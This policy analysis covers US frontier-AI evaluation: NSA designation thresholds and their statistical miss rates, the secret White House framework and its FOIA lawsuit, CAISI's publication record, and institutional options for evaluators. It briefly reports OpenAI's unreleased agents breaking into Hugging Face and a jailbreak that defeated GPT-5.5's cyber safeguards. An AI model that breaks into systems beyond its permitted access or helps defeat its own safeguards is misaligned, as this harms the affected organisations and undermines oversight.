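But developers can't opt out of the designation. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Once a model is on sale, the NSA can assess it without the developer's cooperation, although the public version may refuse many of the tasks.

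An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days. Breaking Defense reported that Trump rejected that version hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, welcomed the 30-day period because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Thirty days is too short for most laboratory studies with volunteers but enough for automated tests, since the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in less than a week.

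### The framework of August 2026

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials reviewed it with leading AI companies on August 4. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting, which also included Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so public accounts of its contents come mainly from people briefed on it.

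Axios' sources described a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. They said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk."

"State-of-the-art" is a relative standard that moves whenever a better model appears. The executive order's threshold could instead be absolute, such as the ability to break into a certain kind of network, but almost every new model might eventually qualify, which could overwhelm the reviewers. A relative standard would limit review to the leading models, so a developer six months behind could release a model without review even if it was as dangerous as one the government had already examined. Axios expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out.

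Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the test results more relevant to the product customers will get. But a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The America First Policy Institute warns that powerful unreleased systems could go unreviewed, and wants companies to disclose them at any stage of development. An unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so internal use can be dangerous.

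During the review, the model would be in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees' access would be limited. Nolan understood "employees" to mean the developer's employees. If so, the framework would reduce the risk from internal use, but only for a month, and it would somewhat hinder a company that relies on the model for its research. The security measures are necessary because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, sensitive details about many companies' models could attract attackers to the federal systems that hold them.

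Various officials would carry out the review, rather than a single agency. How this fits with the NSA director's power to designate models is unclear. In late August, Defense One noted that the NSA deputy director's remarks did not establish that companies had begun providing models under the program.

### How often a threshold misses a dangerous model

The real threshold is secret, but a hypothetical one can show what errors to expect. Suppose the NSA gives each model 50 hacking tasks and designates any model that completes at least 25 (50%). A new model has a true success rate of 55% on such tasks, so it should be designated.

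On average the model will complete 27.5 tasks. The standard deviation is √(50 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 3.5 tasks, so a score below 25 would not be unusual. The exact chance of completing 24 or fewer is the sum, for every *k* from 0 to 24, of

C(50, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 50. The sum is about 0.20. The test therefore misses this model one time in five, even if the evaluators do everything right.

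Now suppose the model succeeds only 45% of the time when the testers run it, because their prompts and tools are poor or because its safeguards are still on and it refuses some tasks. An attacker with better tools or a way around the safeguards would still get it to succeed 55% of the time. The table shows how often the test would fail to flag the model.

| Number of tasks | Good elicitation (55% in the test) | Weak elicitation (45% in the test) |
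|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 72% |
| 100 | 13% | 82% |
| 200 | 7% | 91% |
| 400 | 2% | 97% |

A longer test is more accurate if elicitation is good, but if elicitation is weak, it makes the evaluators more certain of the wrong answer. In that case, they would do better to improve the tools and remove the safeguards before adding tasks. The request for nearly finished models may therefore be a problem, because it is not publicly known whether developers would remove the safeguards for the review.

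The evaluators can also lower the pass mark, for example by designating every model unless its score rules out, with 95% confidence, a true rate of 50% or more. On 50 tasks, they would then designate any model that completed 19 or more. With good elicitation, the test would miss the 55% model less than 1% of the time, but it would also designate about two-thirds of models with a true rate of 40%.

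Whether a low threshold is worth the extra false alarms depends on what a designation leads to. If it only leads to a month of government access, false alarms do fairly little harm, and a low threshold makes sense. If it can delay a release for months, developers have a good reason to object. A doubtful result in a test for danger is a reason to designate the model, unlike in a military test, where it is a reason not to field the weapon.

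The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the pass mark, because officials applying the same threshold to two hacking benchmarks could designate different models. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and would have exceeded a 50% threshold, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and would not. Both would have exceeded 50% on CTF-Archive, but Opus 4.8 would have fallen just short, at 48.4% with a standard error of 3 points.

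### How voluntary is the program?

Events in June 2026 suggested that a developer might face consequences for refusing to cooperate. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. About two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model," according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first previewed the model to a small group of partners on June 26. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

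The NSA's classified benchmark was not due until August, so the request to OpenAI probably did not follow from a formal designation. Officials seem to have decided case by case.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer. The Center is a liberal advocacy group and a strong critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime."

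The administration gave up little by barring licensing in the order, according to Just Security, because it could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without using an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The bar also applies only to section 3 of the order, so it does not limit the Commerce Department's existing legal powers over exports.

Still, the program falls short of a licensing system in some ways. No developer needs a certificate before releasing a model, OpenAI's limited preview lasted about two weeks, and the administration later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces." Relying on goodwill may be worse for developers than a license in one respect, since a licensing law would normally provide published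 criteria and a way to appeal.

Congress could make the consequences more explicit. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* raises the question of whether Congress will eventually tie pre-release review to eligibility for government contracts or export approvals. If it did, a company could still refuse the review but might lose sales.

### One agency as both standard-setter and judge

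Under the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this weakens the program's credibility because no outside expert can catch mistakes, and proposes adding independent assessors.

Both older traditions separate testing from setting the threshold and acting on the result. In the military, a service states what a weapon must do, testers judge whether it does so, and the secretary decides whether to buy it. NIST publishes error rates for face recognition without setting a pass mark, so each buyer decides what error rate to accept. In both cases, someone other than the tester can ask whether the standard was sensible.

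If the NSA sets its threshold too high, it may fail to designate a dangerous model, and nobody may realize until an attack. If the threshold is too low, a developer may suspect an error but be unable to contest a test it can't see. The agency also wants early access to the best models for its own work, and a lower threshold would let it ask for more of them.

One good argument for the double role is speed. An agency that controls both the tasks and the threshold can revise them as soon as it learns of a new kind of attack. If another body had to approve every change, the review could use up much of the 30-day window. Liu acknowledges that an outside assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable.

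The NSA can also build tasks from its secret knowledge of foreign intrusions without revealing how it learned of them. The NSA's AI security center says on its web page that it brings a "hacker mindset" to defense, though agencies tend to describe themselves favorably.

Finally, developers can't train their models on a secret benchmark, but keeping one secret doesn't require the NSA or classification. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private and still publishes the models' scores.

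Together, these arguments support letting the NSA write and run the cyber tests, but they support letting it choose the threshold less strongly. That choice depends on how much risk the country will accept and how much delay it will impose on developers, and knowledge of hacking doesn't settle either question. Another agency with cleared staff could approve the threshold once, before any model took the test, without slowing down each review.

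Some proposals would make at least part of the standard public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the red-team benchmarks classified but adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. Computing power would be the simpler measure, but it would become less reliable as developers learned to train equally capable models with less of it.

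The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would replace a single threshold with a scale of hazard levels, like the biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels together. Each level would require certain safeguards, so developers would know what they had to do when a model reached it. A designation under Executive Order 14409 does not come with a list of required safeguards.

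## Deciding what to publish

The threshold for covered frontier models is secret, and so are the scores that the NSA compares with it. NIST and the operational test office usually tell the public much more. In June 2026, however, officials reportedly told the NIST center to stop publishing evaluations, and at the end of July the test office took down the links to its annual reports.

### What each institution normally publishes

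NIST publishes mostly out of habit. No law appears to require its center to release an evaluation of any particular model. According to a letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, the administration directed the center in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and propaganda, but only "as appropriate."

Other laws limit what NIST can release about a company's product. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets they learn at work, unless another law authorizes the disclosure. Federal laboratories often do joint research under cooperative research and development agreements, which protect a partner's confidential information and can keep some joint results private for up to five years. NIST says the center has signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S.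 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the center's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memorandums of understanding. The texts of these memorandums do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer can block a report or only check it for trade secrets.

Confidentiality matters most before a model's release, when even its name may be secret. After release, competitors can test the model themselves, and a failure rate measured by NIST reveals little about how the developer trained it. A developer may still want to hide a bad score, but a score is not a trade secret just because it is embarrassing.

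The operational test office has a legal duty to report each year. If its report is classified or controlled (unclassified, but with restricted access), section 139 of Title 10 requires the director to give Congress another version that is neither. If the rule didn't cover controlled information, the department could keep an unclassified report from the public. The risk was real, since Breaking Defense reported in December 2021 that the office planned to restrict information on weapons programs.

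A second law, section 122a, requires the department to publish online the reports it must send to Congress. It exempts classified and proprietary information, and anything the secretary decides to withhold for national security reasons.

The NSA keeps its work secret by default. Executive Order 14409 does not require it to give Congress even an unclassified summary (Hickok 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

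### The instruction to the NIST center

The first restriction came in May 2026, when the Commerce Department removed the section about CAISI's three new testing agreements from its website. The removal kept very little secret, since CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) still described the agreements in June, including the plans for testing models before and after release.

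President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. No text of the instruction appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the pause covered every model or when it was supposed to end.

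Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

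Three weeks later, on July 17, CAISI reported on another Chinese model in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), nine days after finishing the work. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute followed on July 23, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. Either the pause had ended or officials had made an exception for Chinese models. Budd's letter may have helped, but there is no public evidence that it did.

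Readers who relied on NIST's website would not have noticed a pause, because the gap between evaluations was not unusually long. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report 77 days after its previous evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on May 1. Before that, it had gone 140 days without publishing an evaluation, and nobody had reported an instruction to stop.

On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained about a different omission. In 2025 CAISI had reported how often DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese government positions, but its latest evaluations of Chinese models left this out. In his letter, Khanna asked whether CAISI will test future models for propaganda and censorship. The June instruction probably did not cause the omission, because the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out more than a month earlier and covered five subjects,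 none of them censorship.

### Twenty-five years of test reports

On May 14, the operational test office's publications page still listed every annual report since 2000, according to POGO. On July 30 the office removed the links. The page then offered only the current list of weapons programs the office oversees. Opening that list required a Common Access Card, which the department issues to military personnel and some government employees and contractors.

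The files themselves stayed online for at least a few weeks. Defense News reports that readers now need a card to see the collection, but POGO found on August 17 that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the annual reports on the same website. Search engines could also find many of them. POGO then put copies on its own site.

The department called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture." An official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of the military's vulnerabilities.

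Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on August 12 to ask what analysis the removal was based on and when the reports will return. They requested answers by August 26 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

POGO says the removal appears to violate federal laws. The letter relies on section 139, but the passage it quotes is about giving Congress an unclassified report, which the office can do without a website. The rule about posting reports online is a better basis for the complaint. The department could invoke the national security exception, but it would be hard to explain why documents written for the public, some more than 20 years old, had become dangerous by July 30.

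### The lawsuit over the voluntary framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News found it still unreleased in September.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon sent 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus could learn little from them except the names of two officials involved (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

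Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The administration nevertheless declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the letter:

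| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

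The records are secret, but the index shows that the earliest message is dated June 25. The government uses these messages to tell developers which trusted partners it has cleared to use a covered model before its release, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before the date on the framework. Some of the first messages may have been about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI began its limited preview of that model on June 26.

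National security is the government's strongest reason for withholding the framework, because courts usually defer to it on such matters. Its claim of internal deliberation looks weaker, because that exemption mainly protects advice given before a decision. Officials had finished the framework and gone through it with several companies on August 4. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6.

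### The position in December

| Material | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Announcement of the May agreements | Absent from NIST's list of the center's releases in early December; copies exist elsewhere |
| Reports on American models | None devoted to an American model since December 2024; no public withdrawal of the June instruction |
| Reports on Chinese models | Three since the instruction, the latest on September 17 |
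| Test office's annual reports | Links missing and files still online at POGO's check on August 17; POGO has copies |
| Voluntary framework | Withheld in full on October 30; no ruling known as of November 6 |

The test office's next annual report, expected in early 2027, should show whether the department intends to keep new reports off its public pages as well as old ones.

### Counting the NIST center's evaluations

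The center has published at least eight evaluations of particular models since 2024. This count combines NIST's list of releases with individual reports, because the list omits at least one report, on Kimi K2 Thinking. The count excludes studies of testing methods, such as the one on agent hijacking.

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), with the UK | United States | Cyber, biology, AI development, safeguards |
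| December 18, 2024 | OpenAI o1, with the UK | United States | Cyber, biology, AI development |
| September 30, 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | China | Cyber, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship |
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Cyber, censorship |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Cyber |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | Cyber, biology safeguards, hijacking, jailbreaks |
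| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK | China | Cyber, including safeguards |
| September 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | Cyber, possibly others |

All eight reports cover cyber, three cover biology and two cover censorship. None is known to cover chemical weapons, although the center's mandate includes them. In October, FedScoop described chemistry results for about 30 models, but those came from the center's partner Scale AI.

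Some accounts give a much higher total. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations before the June instruction. But NIST had said CAISI had completed more than 40, some of them on unreleased models. Only five of the reports in the table had come out by then, fewer than one for every eight completed evaluations. The two totals may count different things, since the first DeepSeek report compared seven models, but counting that report as seven evaluations would raise the published total only to 11.

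Most of the center's evaluations were therefore already unpublished in June. NIST generally published its methods and its reports on Chinese models, but much less about the tests it ran under agreements with American developers.

The shift toward Chinese models also began well before the instruction. The last report devoted to an American model came out almost 18 months earlier, and the three reports published between then and June 2026 were all about Chinese open-weight models. Counting the January 2025 hijacking study, which tested attacks on an American model, would shorten the gap by only a month.

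The June 2025 change of mandate probably explains much of the tilt. It added adversaries' systems to the center's work, and a month later the AI Action Plan called for published evaluations of Chinese models. In March 2026, before any reported instruction, a NIST presentation (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. One was tracking competition with China, and two others concerned the spread of American AI at home and abroad.

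Open-weight models are also easier to write about, because the center can download them without signing an agreement. Confidentiality is only a partial explanation, though. In 2026 the British institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that included a jailbreak that defeated its safeguards against malicious cyber use, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Evidently a developer can give a government access to a closed model and accept some unflattering publicity. The center's agreements may have stricter terms.

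The reports on Chinese models still tell readers something about American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives scores for GPT-5 and Opus 4. The GLM-5.2 report also names American models, and it was released after the June instruction, so the instruction didn't keep every American score private. But these scores are included for comparison, and the evaluators switched off the American products' protective filters for the cyber tests. A bank choosing an American model would learn more about how well it can attack a network than about how well its filters stop an attacker from using it.

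### Reasons for secrecy

A published evaluation can help criminals choose the best model for breaking into networks. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was better at this than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. If they had found the same problem in a closed American model, its developer could have improved the filters or closed suspicious accounts. But nobody can withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

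This argument fits poorly with what the center publishes, since its reports cover the models that developers can control least. In the center's defense, anyone can test an open-weight model, so competent hackers would soon have discovered what Kimi K3 could do. The reports also warn businesses that are considering the model, though buyers of American models need warnings too.

The classified benchmark has a separate justification. Hickok, who opposes the secrecy, says that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Publishing the tasks could reveal this if they showed which flaws the NSA knew about. Publishing only a score reveals much less, because a foreign hacker who learns that a model solved 60% of the tasks still doesn't know what they were.

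The Defense Department's argument about its test reports is more general and rests on a long-standing worry among intelligence agencies that someone could combine many harmless facts into a harmful one. For example, one report might show that a ship's radar fails in heavy rain, a budget document that the Navy has put off the repair until 2029, and a news photograph that the ship is leaving for a region with a monsoon. Someone who put the three together would know roughly when and where the ship was vulnerable.

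AI makes this kind of search much faster. If the 25 annual reports averaged 300 pages, an analyst reading 40 pages an hour would need almost 190 hours to read them, while a language model could search them all in minutes. This matters most for small groups that can't afford analysts. A major power could have paid analysts to read the reports at any time in the past 25 years, and probably kept copies of them.

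Evaluators also have to keep test questions out of models' training data. Publishing only the scores mostly solves this, but a developer who can submit a model repeatedly can still learn from the scores. Suppose it submits ten equally good versions and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest score will on average be about 4.6 points above the versions' true ability, and the developer may advertise that score. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or reporting the average.

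Finally, a company in a voluntary program might withhold its next model if it expects the government to publicize every fault. The center could reduce this risk by agreeing on publication rules with the company before testing a model.

### What secrecy costs

When evaluators publish their methods, outsiders can find mistakes. The 21-page GLM-5.2 report from NIST's CAISI has appendices on the benchmarks, the test setup and the statistics. If CAISI had released only a ranking, outsiders could not have noticed that its margins of error on ExploitBench look too small.

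Secrecy also makes oversight harder. The lead lawyer in the framework case, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption and mistakes that more transparency could prevent. El-Mallawany represents one side, and no public evidence shows that officials have used the framework corruptly. But a smaller developer can't check whether the government treats it the same as its larger rivals, because it can't see the rules or the list of trusted partners.

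The law still requires the office to send its findings to Congress, so the committees can read new reports whatever happens to the website. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that opposes wasteful spending, was therefore partly right when he told Military Times that Congress has much less information for decisions on weapons without the test reports. The loss is greater for journalists, outside engineers and voters, who often notice problems that busy committees miss.

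In 1986, Congress gave the test office responsibility for live-fire tests after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Defense News. It is easier to mislead people about a later program if the public record contains only what its managers choose to say.

Network defenders lose information as well. Hickok notes that many cybersecurity staff at critical infrastructure companies will not know how models score. A power company deciding how quickly to replace old software would benefit from knowing that a widely available model can now exploit it. The voluntary framework can give some companies early access to a model, but it probably won't reach every small utility that needs the warning.

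Restricting documents that are already public does as much harm as withholding unpublished ones, with much less benefit. A foreign intelligence service can still get the test reports from POGO, while a student or a congressional aide may find an empty page and conclude that the reports don't exist. The department would have a better argument for leaving specific dangerous details out of future reports.

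### Publishing verdicts without the tasks

The government could release most of what the public needs without giving attackers much help. For AI models, a reasonable division would be:

| Information | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Kinds and number of tasks, tools, budgets, and whether safeguards were on | Publish with the result |
| Scores or verdicts, with their uncertainty | Publish after the model's release, with a short delay if a serious flaw needs fixing |
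| Individual tasks and answers | Keep private while in use; publish harmless ones after retiring them |
| Working exploits and jailbreak prompts | Give to the developer and to the makers of affected software |
| Intelligence sources behind a task | Restrict to cleared evaluators and reviewers |

Evaluators already do some of this with CAISI's PortBench and the NIST program Kelley described, whose test data stay private. NIST's November draft on measuring uplift shows that the June instruction didn't stop the center from publishing methods. But there are no regular reports on American models.

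The British evaluation of GPT-5.5 shows what such a report can include. The institute reported that a jailbreak had worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI provided for the test, that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and that a configuration problem had kept the institute from checking the final version. Customers can use all of this without knowing the jailbreak prompt.

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually report it privately and give the company time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing the details. A similar fixed delay would work for many flaws in closed AI models. It would do less for open-weight models, since people can keep using old copies.

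The NSA could publish useful facts about its benchmark without revealing the threshold, such as how often the test would miss a model slightly above it. The hypothetical 50-task test would miss a model five points above the threshold 20% of the time. Congress could see from that figure that the test was too short, but it would be almost useless to a hacker. The agency could also say whether developers had removed their safeguards, which affects the result even more.

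A summary can't reveal every flaw in a secret test, just as a summary would not have exposed the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent reviewers with clearances, who could inspect the tasks. Publishing the harmless tasks once they were too easy would let everyone else check the evaluators' past work, but some cyber tasks would have to stay secret while people still used the vulnerable software.

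The timing of the decision to publish also matters. Suppose a center tests ten American models, finds serious faults in four and releases reports only on the other six. Even if all six reports were accurate, readers would get the false impression that American models had no serious faults. The center could avoid this by announcing each completed evaluation within a fixed period after the model's release, even when it had to withhold the findings.

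## Choosing where evaluation should sit

Anyone designing an evaluation office has to decide which department it will answer to, or whether to use people outside the government. Current American proposals would put testing in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, research centers or private audit firms. Britain and France have each chosen a different mixture of civilian and security bodies.

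### What other industries do

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine audit systems for guidance, including those for aircraft, radio equipment and company accounts. They found that government staff do more of the work when a failure could hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, claims are expensive to check and the evidence is sensitive. For aircraft, officials help write the tests, gather the evidence and judge it, whereas for radio equipment, private auditors gather and judge the evidence and officials assess the auditors.

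On this reasoning, governments should run the frontier model tests that need deep access or sensitive knowledge. Private firms, supervised by officials, could check a developer's security and management and run standard benchmarks.

The study describes who conducts audits but doesn't measure how well the audits work. It also excludes military uses and treats all public bodies as one group, so it can't show whether NIST or the NSA would do better.

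Stein and colleagues estimate that an American evaluation body might need hundreds of people, with up to a dozen gathering evidence on a single threat. Suppose an office tests 30 models a year for three threats, and 12 people spend four weeks on each threat for each model. Each model then takes 144 person-weeks, so the office needs 98 testers if each works 44 weeks a year. The think tank IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000 for the NIST center, and at that rate the testers' pay alone would cost $19 million a year.

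### A civilian office

A civilian office can recruit from the open research community and publish its work there. It doesn't buy weapons or break into foreign networks, so outsiders have less reason to suspect its results. But it usually lacks classified knowledge and the power to require access to models.

Britain's AI Security Institute has reduced the first problem by working with security agencies. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 ministers renamed it and said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They also announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse and a partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory. The American center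 lost its civil rights mandate four months later, so placing an evaluator in a civilian agency does little to keep its mandate broad.

The British institute has become more open about individual models. Its first large set of results, in May 2024, identified five models only by color names such as Red and Purple. Several of them had answered more than 600 expert questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. By 2026 the institute was publishing reports on named models, including one on the jailbreak of GPT-5.5, as well as an account of its own accident. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

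The US House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would write the NIST center into law. The committee approved the bill 29–0. The bill would allow both classified and unclassified tests and let the center's director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. It would also bar any government from using information from a developer to regulate that developer's related activities. After the export order against Anthropic in June, this restriction might make companies more willing to lend the center an unprotected model.

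The bill would still leave the center weak. Testing would stay voluntary, publication would be optional, and the section would expire after five years. The center could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and a company might argue that this covers the scores of a model it had lent the center. The center would not need Z.ai's consent to publish a test of a model that anyone can download, so it would probably keep publishing mostly about Chinese models.

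The bill authorizes $20 million a year, which is twice the center's current appropriation but would barely pay the 98 testers in the example. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered and then withdrew an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million.

### A defense or intelligence agency

An intelligence agency knows how real attackers work and already has cleared staff and secure computers. But if it also breaks into foreign networks, as the NSA does, it has a conflict of interest. The Dual_EC affair showed the danger of relying on such an agency's work without checking it.

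Placing evaluation in a security body need not create this conflict, as France shows. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, defends networks but does not collect intelligence. It belongs to the General Secretariat for Defense and National Security, which works for the prime minister. In January 2025 the government announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, which the secretariat coordinates with the economy ministry. The institute's members are ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE) and PEReN, a team of data scientists who help regulators.

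INESIA's mandate covers risks to national security, support for AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of models. It is not a separate legal entity, so its members keep their own staff and managers. This arrangement made it quick to set up, but the coordinators may struggle if two members disagree about a result or if each expects the other to run a test.

France took part in an international exercise on testing AI agents, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The countries involved published the results in July 2025. In its first year, though, INESIA does not seem to have published anything like the British and American reports on individual frontier models.

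Security bodies publish when they have a duty or a reason to. ANSSI publishes certification reports on named security products, and VIGINUM, part of the same secretariat, publishes detailed accounts of foreign disinformation campaigns. The Pentagon's operational test office sent Congress unclassified assessments of weapons for decades, while the civilian NIST center left most of its evaluations unpublished. A legal duty to publish probably matters more than which department does the evaluating. But none of these security bodies was reporting how well a product could attack a network, the kind of result an intelligence agency has most reason to hide.

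The Energy Department is another option for placing evaluation on the security side of government, since it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a classified testing program there. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and parameters. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day. The program would test for loss of control and deception, which no agency now has a public mandate to look for in new models.

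However, the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that had done badly. The developer would get a formal report, and Congress would get a yearly plan with an analysis of the results, but the bill does not require a public version.

### A split by classification

If civilian and national security agencies divide the evaluation work, as in the 2024 national security memorandum, specialists can use classified information and the public can still see the civilian results. Senator Budd's office made a similar case in June 2026, when it asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together.

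Dividing evaluation between civilian and military bodies can leave a task at the boundary with no agency publicly responsible for it. This happened to the classified tests for biological and chemical weapons after President Trump rescinded the memorandum.

A split can also separate two pieces of evidence about the same model. Suppose civilian evaluators find that a model gives good advice on growing bacteria, as many textbooks do. A cleared team finds that the same model can solve an obscure problem that once held up a foreign weapons program. Either result alone may not seem urgent, but someone who saw both would worry. At least one office therefore needs the right to see all the evidence.

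### Research centers as outside assessors

Federally funded research and development centers are run by universities, nonprofits or companies but work mainly for a government sponsor. Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department appoint some of them to check the evaluation standards under Executive Order 14409. The candidates include the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

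These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and Liu points out that their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decisions, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use. Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, so that a rejected company could see what it had to change.

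The centers depend on their sponsor. An assessor that criticized the NSA's threshold would be criticizing part of the department that funds it. The department can also end a center's work abruptly, as happened to the Institute for Defense Analyses when Hegseth cut the operational test office's contractor support.

A center with a different sponsor would avoid the conflict with the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one under the Commerce Department. It notes that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap on most government salaries, and senior researchers at least five times that cap. A research center could compete better for these people than a government office can. A small center would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a large one to the Software Engineering Institute,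 which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up. Existing ones could start sooner, but according to the same proposal, the Software Engineering Institute's AI work focuses on defense rather than the broad evaluation of frontier models that NIST needs. Liu's centers are therefore better suited to checking the NSA's cyber test than to taking over all government evaluation.

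### Private auditors

Private firms can pay market salaries and hire quickly when the number of models grows. Illinois has already taken this approach in SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The main danger is that an auditor who needs the client's business will go easy on the client. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and their work was rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

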